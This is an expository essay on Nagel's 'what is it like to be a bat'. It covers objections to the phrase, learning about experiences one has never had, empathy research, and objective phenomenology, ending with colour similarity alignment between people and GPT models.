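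Hacker's other objection concerns the repetition in "for a bat to be a bat". We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier. This question depends on two contrasts, between women and the men who are also soldiers, and between being a soldier and the other things a woman might be. "What is it like for a doctor to be a doctor?" lacks the contrast between groups, because someone who is not a doctor can't also be one. The question about the bat lacks both contrasts, because only a bat can be a bat and a bat can't be anything else. Hacker thinks there is likewise nothing it is like for me to be me, because nobody else could be me and I couldn't be anyone else.

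If we delete "for a bat", we get "What is it like to be a bat?", and Hacker thinks this can only ask what a bat's life is like. A person might say that human life is full of hope and fear, and someone who knew enough about bats could give the same kind of answer about them without being a bat or resembling one. So in the sense Hacker allows, people can already say what it is like to be a bat.

The argument from contrast seems weak. We can ask what gold is like, as opposed to lead, although no lump of gold could have been lead. Similarly, someone might want to know how a bat's experience differs from a dolphin's without supposing that any bat could have been a dolphin. Nagel's "for the organism" also has a different function from "for a woman". It indicates whose point of view is in question and does not pick out one group of bats from a larger class.

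### Is this ordinary English?

*A Place For 'something It Is Like' In Our Language* (2007) takes Wittgenstein's approach to language seriously, but argues that Hacker was too hasty in calling "something it is like" nonsensical. Greg Janzen replied in 2011 that philosophers use the phrase in a technical sense, so objections based on ordinary English miss the point. Physicists likewise use "work" to mean a transfer of energy, and the word's everyday meaning is no objection to that use.

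Farrell (2016), in *'What it is Like' Talk is not Technical Talk*, rejects Janzen's defence because neither Nagel nor the philosophers who had used the phrase before him called any part of it technical or gave it a special meaning. Bertrand Russell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1926 that we know what it is like to see a star. Wittgenstein wrote in the 1940s that he knew "what it's like to feel sorrow, hope, fear, joy, affection". His use of the phrase is slightly awkward for Hacker and Tilghman, although he often wrote out thoughts that tempted him in order to criticise them.

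In a draft he posted for online discussion, Farrell also collects examples from outside philosophy. In a 1912 translation of Chekhov's *The Seagull*, Nina asks the writer Trigorin what it is like to be famous and what sensations it gives him. A 1938 newspaper described a blind man who regretted losing his sight too early to remember what it is like to see. In 2012 a frightened man in Gaza, then under Israeli air attack, asked what it was like for the children there.

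Hacker can easily explain Nina's question, because fame is a circumstance and she wants to know how Trigorin finds it. The blind man's use of the phrase is harder to explain. Other people could tell him that seeing is wonderful, or that they rarely think about it, but neither answer would give him what he had lost. He seems to have wanted a memory of seeing, and the fact that he used the ordinary phrase for it is fairly good evidence that the phrase covers more than people's attitudes.

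But Farrell's argument does not vindicate Nagel. If the phrase isn't technical, Janzen can't use a special meaning to avoid Hacker's objections, and Farrell does not defend an alternative account. Owesen (2023) defends the technical view against Farrell and others. Robert Howell, in a commentary on Farrell's draft, doubts that it matters whether the phrase is technical, because the critics' real worry is that it misleads people, and everyday language can easily do that. He adds that in his experience students, aunts and a taxi driver understand the phrase quickly. Another philosopher replied that it is easy to nod at "what it is like", and that he was no longer sure what his students had in mind when they did.

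### How the sentence might work

Hellie (2007), in *'There's something it's like' and the Structure of Consciousness*, points out that a philosopher who accepts Nagel's definition might hope to learn about consciousness by working out what the definition's words mean. Stoljar (2016), in *The Semantics of 'What it's like' and the Nature of Consciousness*, argues that "what it's like" sentences describe "affective relations" between events and individuals. "Affective" here means only that an event affects someone in some way, not necessarily emotionally.

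D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, in *Two Notions of Resemblance and the Semantics of 'What it's Like'*, explain this with an example about bungee jumping. Bill jumps, and Mary gets anxious whenever he does. We can ask what it is like for Bill to jump, but also what it is like *to Mary* for Bill to jump. The full sentence therefore has two places to fill, one for the individual whom the event affects (x) and one for the individual who takes part in it (y):

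There is something it is like to x for y to V if and only if y's V-ing affects x in some way.

When someone has a toothache, x and y are normally the same person, but they can differ, as when a parent lies awake over a child's toothache.

This suggests a reply to Hacker's complaint about repetition. The same animal fills both places in "what it is like for a bat to be a bat". The repetition makes the phrase clumsy, but "Ruth is annoyed with Ruth" is clumsy in the same way and still makes sense.

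D'Ambrosio and Stoljar also offer an explanation for the odd behaviour of "like". They quote an example of Hellie's, in which someone asks what San Francisco is like and is told that it is dense, hilly and expensive. The word "like" disappears from that answer too, since the city is hilly, not *like* hilly, yet the question is still good English. They argue that "resembles" has two readings. "Alice resembles a member of the basketball team" can mean that she looks like one particular player. It can also mean that she has properties typical of players, such as being very tall, and this could be true even if the team had no members. On the second reading, to say what something is like is to give some of its properties.

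The distinction also deals with David Lewis's objection that if you have never tasted Marmite, you don't learn what Vegemite is like by hearing that it tastes like Marmite. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar reply that this counts only against the reading on which one thing resembles another. Gaskin (2019), in *A defence of the resemblance meaning of 'What it's like'*, agrees that "like" can mean "resembles", but argues that Stoljar's affective analysis fails. The linguistic question remains open, though there are now some reasonable ways to make the sentence grammatical.

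A grammatical sentence may still tell us little about consciousness. Lying in the sun affects a rock in some way, since the sun warms it. Nagel's definition excludes the rock only if it means ways of affecting someone that involve experience, but experience is what he wanted to define. D'Ambrosio and Stoljar say that this relation of affecting is typically experiential but need not be, since we can also ask what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union. Stoljar denies that this makes Nagel's definition empty, but the definition probably helps only people who already have some idea of what experience is.

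Philosophers have also read different theories into the same words. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Joseph Gottlieb's "Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness"*, some take "there is something it is like for Michael to perceive a tree" to mean that Michael feels some way as a result. Others take it to mean that his perceiving seems some way to him, which is closer to the theory that a conscious state is one its owner is aware of. In *Replies to Commentators*, Gottlieb (2020) complains that some philosophers treat the phrase as evidence for that theory, or even proof of it. He has come to think that the phrase is "a good pointer" to what philosophers are interested in, but not much more. That seems right about Nagel's use of it too, since the phrase directs attention to experience but can't show that experience has features nobody could describe.

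### Nothing to represent, or nothing hidden?

Even if Hacker is right, Daniel could ask Ruth what her evening had been like, and she could tell him that it was awful, that she was grieving for her mother, and that it began when she found a recipe in her mother's handwriting. If he believed her, he would represent her grief, just as he did when their friend told him about it. Hacker denies that an experience has any further quality beyond what it was and how its subject found it, but he doesn't deny that people and animals have experiences, or that they find them pleasant or frightening.

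If Tilghman's objection succeeds, there is a great deal to represent, and none of it is hidden in principle. The same is true of the bat, since people can find out which sense it uses, what it detects, and whether it is afraid. Tilghman's note on red suggests a similar conclusion about colour, because he says we have all the words we need for red and doesn't deny that people see it.

This is easier to accept for what Ruth can tell Daniel than for what he still can't imagine afterwards. A migraine and a night of grief may both be awful, and Hacker would distinguish them by saying that one is a headache and the other is grief. Daniel can say that too without ever having grieved, so he seems to be in the same position as the blind man, who could say what seeing was. Hacker might answer that both men lack an experience, not information. That would bring him close to Lewis and Nemirow's view of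 Mary, which also implies that Daniel isn't missing a fact.

The objection weakens Nagel's claim that there are facts about bats that humans could never comprehend, because the phrase "what it is like" isn't enough to show that such facts exist. But people still can't imagine perceiving a moth by sonar, whether or not they ask what it is like.

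## Learning about experiences one has never had

Daniel will find out what grief is like when someone close to him dies. It is less clear whether he can find out beforehand. He could read about grief, ask Ruth about hers, or try to imagine a larger loss based on those he has had. How much this would teach him depends partly on what kind of knowledge he lacks.

### What experience teaches

David Lewis, who thought that Mary gains only abilities when she first sees red, used the example of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread popular in Australia. Someone who has never tasted it doesn't know what tasting it is like and can't learn this from chemistry or physiology, but they know after one bite. Some philosophers conclude that the taster has gained information that the sciences leave out. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis said that a materialist must reject this conclusion,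 because if there were such information, two possibilities could be exactly alike in every way the sciences cover and still differ.

Lewis answered that the taster gains the ability to recognise the taste, to imagine it, and to predict their own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who knows the taste can tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) replaced prediction with remembering, and this list is now the standard version. Lessons don't impart these abilities, much as reading about swimming doesn't teach anyone to swim.

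Lewis explained why with an imaginary device that has two parts. One part stores the information it is given and reasons about it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to, and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The device might store a complete description of a pattern and still have no template for it, because nothing in its design turns descriptions into templates. When it is exposed to the pattern, it gains the ability to recognise it but no new information. Lewis suggested that people "might be rather like that". If so, people need experience only because of how they happen to be built, and anything else that installed the right template would work as well.

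Paul Raymont has argued against Lewis that knowing what an experience is like can't be the same as having any set of abilities, and *The Ability Hypothesis* (2016) defends Lewis. Stoljar, in *Lewis on materialism and experience*, considers the different objection that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. Someone tasting a food for the first time would then learn a fact. But Lewis may have denied less than his critics suppose. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, complains that almost everyone takes him to exclude factual knowledge altogether, because they miss what he meant by "information". In the 1983 postscript, Lewis connects gaining information with ruling out possibilities. A mourner who thinks "so this is what it's like" might be thinking something true without ruling out any way the world could have been.

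Lewis's account helps explain how someone could partly know what an experience is like. A person may recognise the smell of a childhood home but be unable to call it to mind. Daniel might be able to imagine some of what grief is like but fail to recognise it when he feels it.

### Imagining parenthood

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) uses Lewis's point to argue that couples can't rationally decide whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like, as they often do. To choose rationally in this way, they would have to estimate how good or bad each outcome would be for them, multiply each value by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. Paul argues that they can't estimate the values because a person's first child brings an experience that is "not projectable" from earlier ones, just as Mary can't work out what red is like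 from black and white.

Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. It may also be personally transformative, if it changes what they most care about. Couples can't avoid the problem by predicting that parenthood will be wonderful, because they would still need to know how intense the feeling would be. Even if a guess turned out to be right, Paul thinks relying on it would not have been rational. She concludes that couples can't rationally decide for or against having a child based on what it would be like.

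In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) thinks people can sometimes learn what an experience is like by imagining it. Someone who has hiked other desert trails and seen pictures of an oasis can imagine hiking to an oasis they have never visited. They do this by adding to, subtracting from and modifying their past experiences, which Kind calls imaginative scaffolding. Nagel thought this method would fail to show us what it is like to be a bat.

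Suppose Daniel and his partner are expecting a baby, and he tries to imagine being a father. He starts with the tiredness, imagining the week he once sat up with a sick puppy going on for months. He adds the weight of a baby in his arms, which he knows from holding his nephew. Paul could accept all of this, since she grants that someone can learn from other people's children what it is like to hold a baby or change a nappy. Then he tries to imagine loving the child. He has loved his parents, his partner and his dog. He takes the protectiveness he felt towards the puppy, adds the permanence of his tie to his parents, removes any shared history, and makes the feeling stronger.

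Paul and Kind disagree about this last step, from the kinds of love Daniel has felt to love for his own newborn child. Paul thinks that nothing he has felt is close enough. Mothers have hormonal changes from carrying, bearing and caring for a baby, and new fathers have them too, but babysitting a niece doesn't cause them. She thinks that hearing what parental love resembles would not help him either, as in Lewis's example of Vegemite and Marmite. Even a perfect duplicate of Daniel who had already become a father probably could not tell him enough.

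Kind replies that it is hard to say which experiences count as new kinds of experience. Climbers report that Everest changed their lives, but a climber who has already been up Kilimanjaro and used crampons and oxygen has had every relevant kind of experience, unless climbing Everest is its own kind. If kinds are that narrow, tasting this particular strawberry is also a new kind of experience. The varieties of love differ, but she doubts that any of them is in principle unknowable to someone who has felt the others.

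Kind also thinks that imagining is a skill most people hardly practise. Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle, takes a "cow's eye view" and imagines each design in use with different breeds and in different weather. Her designs worked as she had predicted, although experienced handlers had doubted them. Kind suspects that most prospective parents spend a few minutes at most trying to imagine parental love and then conclude that nobody could.

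Grandin could build a cattle chute and see whether the animals walked through it, but Daniel can't check his imagined love against anything until the baby arrives. Kind sets aside whether imagination justifies what people learn through it, and she leaves open whether imagining a new kind of love produces the same feeling the person will later have. Kind makes a good case that Daniel could imagine fatherhood correctly, but Paul's argument requires only that Daniel couldn't tell beforehand whether he had.

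The evidence so far is thin. Kind mentions that a few people in her audiences said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love and found it much as they had expected. But they were judging afterwards, when it may be hard to remember what they had expected. According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something they could not have learned otherwise. That feeling would not settle the matter either, because a parent might have it even if they had imagined parenthood fairly accurately.

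Other philosophers think Daniel could choose sensibly without having the experience first. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) argues that parents can tell him how valuable the experience is, even if they can't convey what it is like. Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience will be like for someone depends on the experience's other features and on the person, and that both can be known in advance. For example, a man who knows how he reacts to crying and lost sleep has some evidence about how early fatherhood will feel.

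Kind accepts that seeing colour for the first time may be an exception. She considers Paul Churchland's idea that colour experiences might have parts nobody has noticed, just as a chord seems to be a single sound until a listener learns to hear its notes. A trained musician can imagine an unfamiliar chord from its notes. If colour experiences do have such parts, Mary might be able to imagine red in a similar way, though Kind does not claim to have shown that Mary could.

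### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are in something like Mary's position, although they learn from ordinary conversation rather than a completed science. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny's *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) compared 20 adults born blind with two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked out the animal whose shape didn't match the others. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

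The exception is surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, such as that elephants are grey, they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that they were mostly inferring what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, bats probably have fur because they are mammals. Colour is harder to infer, since closely related animals may differ in colour.

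In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgements about objects they had never heard of.

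So people can understand a lot about how colour works without having seen it, and much of that understanding comes from reasoning rather than memorised facts. But none of these tasks required participants to be able to imagine yellow, or to recognise it if they gained their sight. On Lewis's account, they had filled the part of the device that stores information, but the studies did not test whether they had any templates.

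### Echolocating without knowing it

Human echolocation is nearly the opposite case, because people have the experience but know little about it. Some blind people can tell when they are approaching a wall, and many used to say they felt it as a pressure on the face. In 1944 Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach, at Cornell University, had two blind people and two blindfolded sighted people walk towards an obstacle and report when they noticed it. The participants could still do this with their faces covered, but they walked into the obstacle when their ears were plugged.

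In *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) reply to Nagel's statement that bat sonar is unlike any sense we possess. They argue that sighted people also echolocate, as a normal part of perception. Anyone can try it by closing their eyes and talking while moving a book towards and away from their face. Schwitzgebel and Gordon think there is something it is like to do this, though most people deny that they can do it. They agree with Nagel that most people know very little about what echolocating is like, but they think people do it every day without knowing what it is like.

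Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Echolocation and Knowledge*, concludes more generally that we know the outside world, such as the size of a room or the shape of a desk, better than our sensory experience of it, which we know only partially and after reflection. Descartes and Locke thought the opposite. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his argument assumes echoes don't usually feel like pressure on the face. If they do feel that way to some blind people, then those people were wrong about which organ they were using but right about what the experience was like. Plugging their ears can show that they relied on hearing, but not whether they were also wrong about the experience.

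Still, some sighted people use echoes but deny that they echolocate, which suggests that having an experience isn't always enough for knowing what it is like. On Lewis's account, they haven't learned to recognise or imagine the experience of hearing the echoes. They could probably learn. In 2021, Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues reported training 12 blind and 14 sighted people to echolocate by clicking their tongues, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. Both groups improved considerably, and on some tasks did about as well as expert echolocators.

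### Simulation and the other person's character

When Daniel imagines fatherhood, he wants to know what it will be like for him, but with Ruth, he wants to know what grief is like for her. Emotion Researcher's *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy* describes simulation theory, which explains how people do this. According to this theory, Daniel imagines that he is in Ruth's situation, notices what he would think, and attributes that thought to her. He can do this without a theory of how grieving people think.

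The British philosopher Peter Goldie objected that this substitutes Daniel's character for Ruth's. Daniel likes company when he is unhappy, so when he imagines losing his mother, he imagines wanting his friends around him. So he rings Ruth and offers to bring people over, but she would much rather be alone. In *Imagining Being Someone Else*, Maibom reports Goldie's claim that nobody can fully take another person's perspective, because they would have to represent that person's background beliefs, moods, attitudes and personality.

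If Daniel corrects for the difference by reminding himself that Ruth is a private person and working out what follows, he is reasoning about her reserve rather than thinking as she does. Ruth doesn't think "I am a private person" when she texts "just tired". Her reserve makes those words come to mind more readily than others. Goldie's objection is strongest for feelings and decisions that depend on a person's character, and weaker for a toothache. It also allows for partial success, since two old friends may be alike in many of the relevant ways. Goldie recommended paying attention to the other person and to how they differ from oneself.

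### Imagining compared with asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested whether imagining another person's perspective helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. They told some participants to put themselves in the other person's shoes and gave others no such instruction. In 15 of their 25 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, or tried to tell real smiles from fake ones or spot lies. In most of the others, they predicted the preferences or opinions of a partner or a stranger. When the researchers described the tests to 336 people, about 68 per cent predicted that imagining the other person's perspective would help.

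Across all 25 experiments, participants told to imagine the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than those given no such instruction, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect varied between experiments, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction didn't help. Imagination may still be useful, because the uninstructed participants were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt. The experiments show only that a deliberate effort to imagine adds little to what people already do.

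The final experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale, where random guessing would get about three exactly right. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and a third group spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

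| What the predictor did | Answers exactly right (of 20) | Answers they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Asking unsurprisingly helped, but the predictors who had asked reported about the same confidence as the others. Predictors who asked about only half of the statements did better on those and no better on the rest. Eyal and colleagues had chosen unrelated statements, so learning one opinion didn't help predict the others. Feelings are probably more closely connected, so a single honest answer from Ruth might tell Daniel a great deal about her week.

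The results support only part of Goldie's objection. If people went wrong mainly by substituting their own minds for the other person's, reducing that tendency should have made them more accurate. Imagining another perspective did reduce it in some of the experiments, but participants replaced their own views with guesses that were no more accurate. An earlier study of married couples even found that spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that they agreed. Daniel may lack information about Ruth more than the ability to set aside his own perspective.

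All of these experiments tested whether people could identify an emotion or predict an opinion, not whether they knew what the other person's experience was like. Asking the other person might help less with that. Sharing their situation sometimes helps. In one experiment, people guessed how someone had reacted to a series of pictures, and they did far better after looking at the pictures themselves than after watching the other person's face. But sharing a situation can also mislead. A sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold learns something about suddenly losing their sight, but may learn very little about the life of someone who has never been able to see.

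## Describing an experience by its relations to other experiences

At the end of his 1974 essay, Nagel proposed an objective phenomenology that would describe experiences to creatures incapable of having them, without depending on "empathy or the imagination". Someone who wears a blindfold to find out what blindness is like, by contrast, is relying on their own experience. People would need an objective phenomenology to describe the bat's experience of sonar, but Nagel thought they could begin with one another, by developing concepts that would help explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see.

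He expected this to reach "a blank wall eventually", though only after people had managed to express much more than they can now. He didn't think comparisons between the senses would help, because anyone who has both heard a trumpet and seen red should realise how little it explains to say that one is like the other. He was more hopeful about describing the structural features of perception, "even though something would be left out". He also thought the new concepts might teach people something about their own experience, which they rarely see from a distance because familiar terms make it so easy to describe. The aspects of experience that people could describe in this way might also be easier to explain physically.

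Nagel did not develop the proposal further in the essay. In his 2024 preface he mentions it again to correct readers who think he put consciousness beyond the reach of science. He thinks science should expand to include what the physical sciences leave out. He seems to have meant the proposal to include ordinary research as well as new concepts, since he told Ristau that zoologists' findings about bats were the sort of result he had in mind.

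### What structure can convey

The usual example of structure is colour. Colour experiences vary in hue, brightness and saturation (how vivid the colour is). Each experience therefore has a position in a three-dimensional space, where similar colours lie close together. Deleting the colours' names leaves unlabelled points and the distances between them. Someone who had never seen anything could still learn from these that the experiences vary in three ways, and which of them are similar to each other.

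Philosophers who have developed Nagel's suggestion argue that describing colour experiences by their relations to other experiences does tell us what seeing colours is like, though incompletely. They accept Nagel's point that we may never get a concept of what a bat's sonar is like by extending or combining familiar experiences, as someone does when imagining a shade of blue missing from a row of samples.

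But concepts such as number, part and distance don't depend on having had particular experiences. Mathematicians understand spaces with a trillion dimensions, although probably nobody's experience has that structure. To understand a purely structural description of sonar experience, a person would need only concepts like these and the general concept of an experience. Any creature with experiences has some basis for acquiring that general concept.

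A structural description can also be much more specific than a general type such as pain or hunger. Suppose zoologists established that a bat's sonar experiences vary in five ways, and that one of these forms a closed loop, as hue does. We would have ruled out many possibilities, though we still wouldn't know what any of the experiences was like for the bat.

A set of distances could equally describe paint samples or the towns in a county, so it describes experience only if we add that the points are experiences. Defenders of the proposal reply that physics also describes matter largely by its structure, and is still about the physical world. That seems fair, but the structure of another creature's experience is hard to discover. Even a complete physical account of the bat might leave open whether its experiences vary in one way or in ten. Researchers have to infer the structure from the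 bat's brain and behaviour, using some assumption about how these relate to experience.

### What bat neuroscience suggests

The philosopher Kathleen Akins tried to make inferences of this kind in her 1993 paper "What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?". She was questioning Richard Dawkins's idea that bats probably use echoes to build the same kind of internal model of three-dimensional space that people build from light (Salzani 2022, *Looking at Bats*). Akins thought the evidence pointed to something much simpler. Most bats can detect objects by sonar only up to about three metres away (hence "myopic"), and a hunting bat repeats the same routine of search, approach and capture (hence "boring").

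*Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* sets out the rest of Akins's argument to criticise it. Many cells in the part of the bat's brain that processes sound respond only to narrow features of an echo. The bat also seems to discard information it no longer needs. Just before it catches an insect, it knows precisely how far away the insect is but probably little else. Akins imagined a "wingflapper", a pilot inside the bat's brain who steers by dials that show such things as the target's distance and direction. The pilot has so little to work out that a simple control system could do the job. She concluded, with many qualifications, that the bat's sonar experience is probably not an experience of a world of objects, and that the bat may not have a point of view at all. If it doesn't, Nagel was wrong to assume that there is something it is like to be a bat.

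According to the critique, bats are less mechanical than this. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat carries on as if it remembered what it was chasing, whereas a bat following a fixed script would go back to searching. In one experiment, bats changed their calls and flight when an obstacle appeared in a corridor they used, then gradually stopped reacting to it, presumably because they had learned where it was. Bats also use their eyes. In another experiment, partly deafened bats avoided strings two millimetres thick in dim light. And people see whole objects even though many cells in the human brain respond only to narrow features such as edges.

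These replies cast doubt on the claim that bats have no experience of objects. Akins also infers that a creature without such experience has no point of view, but this depends on a theory of consciousness that not everyone accepts. Donald Griffin pointed out that people feel themselves sneeze, even though a sneeze is a reflex.

Whoever is right, the dispute is a good example of objective phenomenology. The two sides disagree about the structure of a bat's experience, specifically whether it contains lasting objects, and they argue from evidence about brain cells and flight paths without trying to imagine being a bat. Some results of this kind are hardly controversial. Monkeys can't detect infrared light, so the amount of it can't change what they see. An animal that can tell red from green probably has different experiences of the two.

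Dennett (1993) draws a bolder conclusion in *Back from the Drawing Board*. He takes Akins to have shown that much of what it is like to be a creature consists of information about its surroundings, such as how near objects hide far ones and distant objects look fuzzy. He challenges Nagel to name any interesting subjective fact that this kind of study will never establish. "Once you've explained everything that happens," he writes, "you've explained everything." He compares people who deny this to someone who believes in "zagnets", which are physically identical to magnets and behave exactly like them but are not really magnets.

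Dennett also doubts that a bat has a single point of view to describe. Different parts of its brain use different information, and one could tell a separate story about each. He thinks the story that counts for a person is roughly the one they will tell if asked, but a bat can't tell any.

Akins was more cautious. In *A bat without qualities?* (1993), she considers the intuition that science might reveal the shape of an experience but miss its "tone or shading", and argues that nobody can know in advance what science will reveal. Dennett's comparison with magnets doesn't remove that intuition. People think there is more to pain than what it does because they have felt it, and nobody has had a reason to think the same of magnets. They may be mistaken about pain, but the comparison doesn't show that they are. It helps to look at a case simple enough that we can list everything in its structure.

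### Matching two sets of experiences

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each rate how different various experiences are from one another. We put Ruth's ratings in a table D, where D_ij is the distance between her experiences i and j, and Daniel's in a table D′. Then we remove the labels, so that nobody can tell which of Daniel's rows belongs with which of Ruth's. The aim is to recover the matching from the distances alone. To do so, we look for the matching T that makes this sum as small as possible:

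Σ_{i,j,k,l} |D_ij − D′_kl|² T_ik T_jl

In the simplest case, T_ik is 1 if we match Ruth's experience i with Daniel's experience k, and 0 if we don't. If we match i with k and j with l, the sum includes the squared difference between Ruth's distance from i to j and Daniel's distance from k to l. All other combinations are multiplied by zero. A total of zero means every distance agrees. Mathematicians call this Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. In practice T can also contain fractions, which researchers interpret as probabilities that two items correspond.

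Suppose the experiences are misery, neutrality and delight, and that for both people neutrality is exactly halfway between the other two. Misery and neutrality are 1 apart, neutrality and delight are 1 apart, and misery and delight are 2 apart. Here are three of the six possible one-to-one matchings:

| Ruth's misery | Ruth's neutrality | Ruth's delight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's misery | Daniel's neutrality | Daniel's delight | 0 |
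| Daniel's delight | Daniel's neutrality | Daniel's misery | 0 |
| Daniel's neutrality | Daniel's misery | Daniel's delight | 4 |

In the last row, Ruth's neutrality and delight are 1 apart, but the experiences matched with them are 2 apart. Her misery and delight are 2 apart, but the experiences matched with them are 1 apart. Each of these two pairs adds 1 to the total, and the sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, so the total is 4.

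The method correctly rules out that matching, but it can't distinguish between the other two. Matching Ruth's misery with Daniel's delight fits the distances exactly as well as the correct matching. So someone who had only these distances would know that there were two opposite feelings and another halfway between them, but not which of the opposites hurt.

Uneven spacing can break the tie. Suppose misery is further from neutrality than delight is, so that the distances are 2, 1 and 3. If this is true of both people, the correct matching still scores 0, while the reversed one scores 4. But if delight is further from neutrality for Daniel, with distances of 1, 2 and 3, the reversed matching scores 0 and the correct one scores 4, so the method gives the wrong answer with a perfect score. Uneven spacing helps only if the two people's experiences are uneven in the same way, which is part of what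 we wanted to find out.

Even when the spacing gives the right matching, we may not learn all we wanted to know. Daniel knows that his own misery hurts, so once he has matched Ruth's misery with his, he can infer that hers hurts too. A creature that had never felt pleasure or displeasure could work out the same matching, but it would learn only that one feeling lies further from the middle than the other.

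Links to action are a better guide. In the second essay of the anniversary edition, Nagel notes that injury typically causes pain, and that pain makes creatures avoid things. We could record for each feeling whether the person tries to prolong it (+1), tries to end it (−1) or does neither (0), and add the squared differences between matched feelings' scores to the total. With the evenly spaced feelings, the correct matching still totals 0. The reversed one now totals 8, because it pairs a feeling that Ruth tries to end with one that Daniel tries to prolong, and vice versa.

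This guide isn't perfect either. Ruth sometimes gets out her mother's recipes knowing that they will make her cry, and someone who is paralysed can be in pain without being able to avoid anything. Nagel similarly points out that the usual links between pain and behaviour depend on nerves and muscles that pain itself may not require. He suspects that pain has a closer, necessary connection to a central state of the nervous system. On this view, pain is what that state feels like from the inside, and the state's tendencies to cause other things are its outward expression.

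Nagel and Dennett could both accept that causes and effects show which end of the scale is misery. Nagel would add that a full list of those causes and effects still leaves out how misery feels, and Dennett would deny that anything is left out. The example doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that similarity is only a small part of what Dennett means by "everything that happens". So it is no objection to his view that distances alone can't identify misery.

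Someone might also doubt that the method compares experiences at all. In *The difficulties of developing an objective phenomenology*, Bîclea argues that two people could never check whether they had the same quality in mind. One might describe the red of an apple so well that the other thought of the red of a particular rose, but neither could confirm that the two reds were alike. Alignment doesn't answer this objection, because it checks only whether the relations are alike. Bîclea adds that people may have experiences they can't attend to or think about. The method would miss these experiences, because people could not rate them for similarity.

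### Colour in people and in language models

Colour is a better test than three evenly spaced feelings because human colour space is lopsided, so fewer wrong matchings can fit perfectly. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) write in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* that the method had already revealed corresponding colour structures in different people. Their own study compared groups of people with each other and with language models.

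The researchers used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. Participants saw pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated each pair from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate every pair. They gave the models hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use to specify amounts of red, green and blue, instead of showing them the colours. They collected five complete sets of ratings from each model and averaged those too.

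To check whether the ratings reflected only a simple calculation from the codes, the researchers included two standard measures of distance between colours. RGB distance uses the amounts of red, green and blue directly, while LAB distance is meant to follow human perception more closely.

They compared the sets of ratings in two ways. The first was an ordinary rank correlation, which assumes that red corresponds to red and blue to blue. The second was alignment without labels. Trying every possible matching of 93 colours isn't feasible, so they ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest total. They then restored the labels and counted how many colours the procedure had matched with themselves. Random matching would get about one right.

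| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB distance | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB distance | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's ratings were enough to match 85 of the 93 colours correctly without labels. GPT-3.5's ratings matched only 11, though its mistakes tended to pair a colour with a similar one. LAB distance correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4's ratings did, yet it matched only four colours. A high correlation doesn't guarantee correct matches, because two sets of ratings may agree that reds are unlike blues but disagree about how the various reds are related.

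In earlier work, Marjieh and colleagues compared human similarity judgements with those of GPT models across six kinds of sensory material. Kawakita and colleagues report that the correlation for colour, based on 23 colours, was as high as 0.8, but they point out that this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple colour formula would do.

The two groups' ratings aligned at only seven of 93 colours. This is some evidence that the method detects real differences in experience, since people with red-green colour blindness have trouble telling apart colours that look quite different to others. But both sets of ratings were averages, which might hide differences even between people with typical vision, so the result doesn't show how well any two individuals would align.

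GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical vision far more closely than the colour-blind participants' ratings did. This makes it hard to believe that similar structure is enough for similar experience, since GPT-4 would then share most people's experience of colour more fully than a person who confuses red with green does. The colour-blind participants were looking at colours and reporting how they looked, while GPT-4 was reading codes and estimating a number. GPT-4 could have learned how people judge colours from their writing, much as adults born blind can learn to reason about colour from conversation. We can learn about experience from a structural description only when we already have reason to think that the thing described has experiences.

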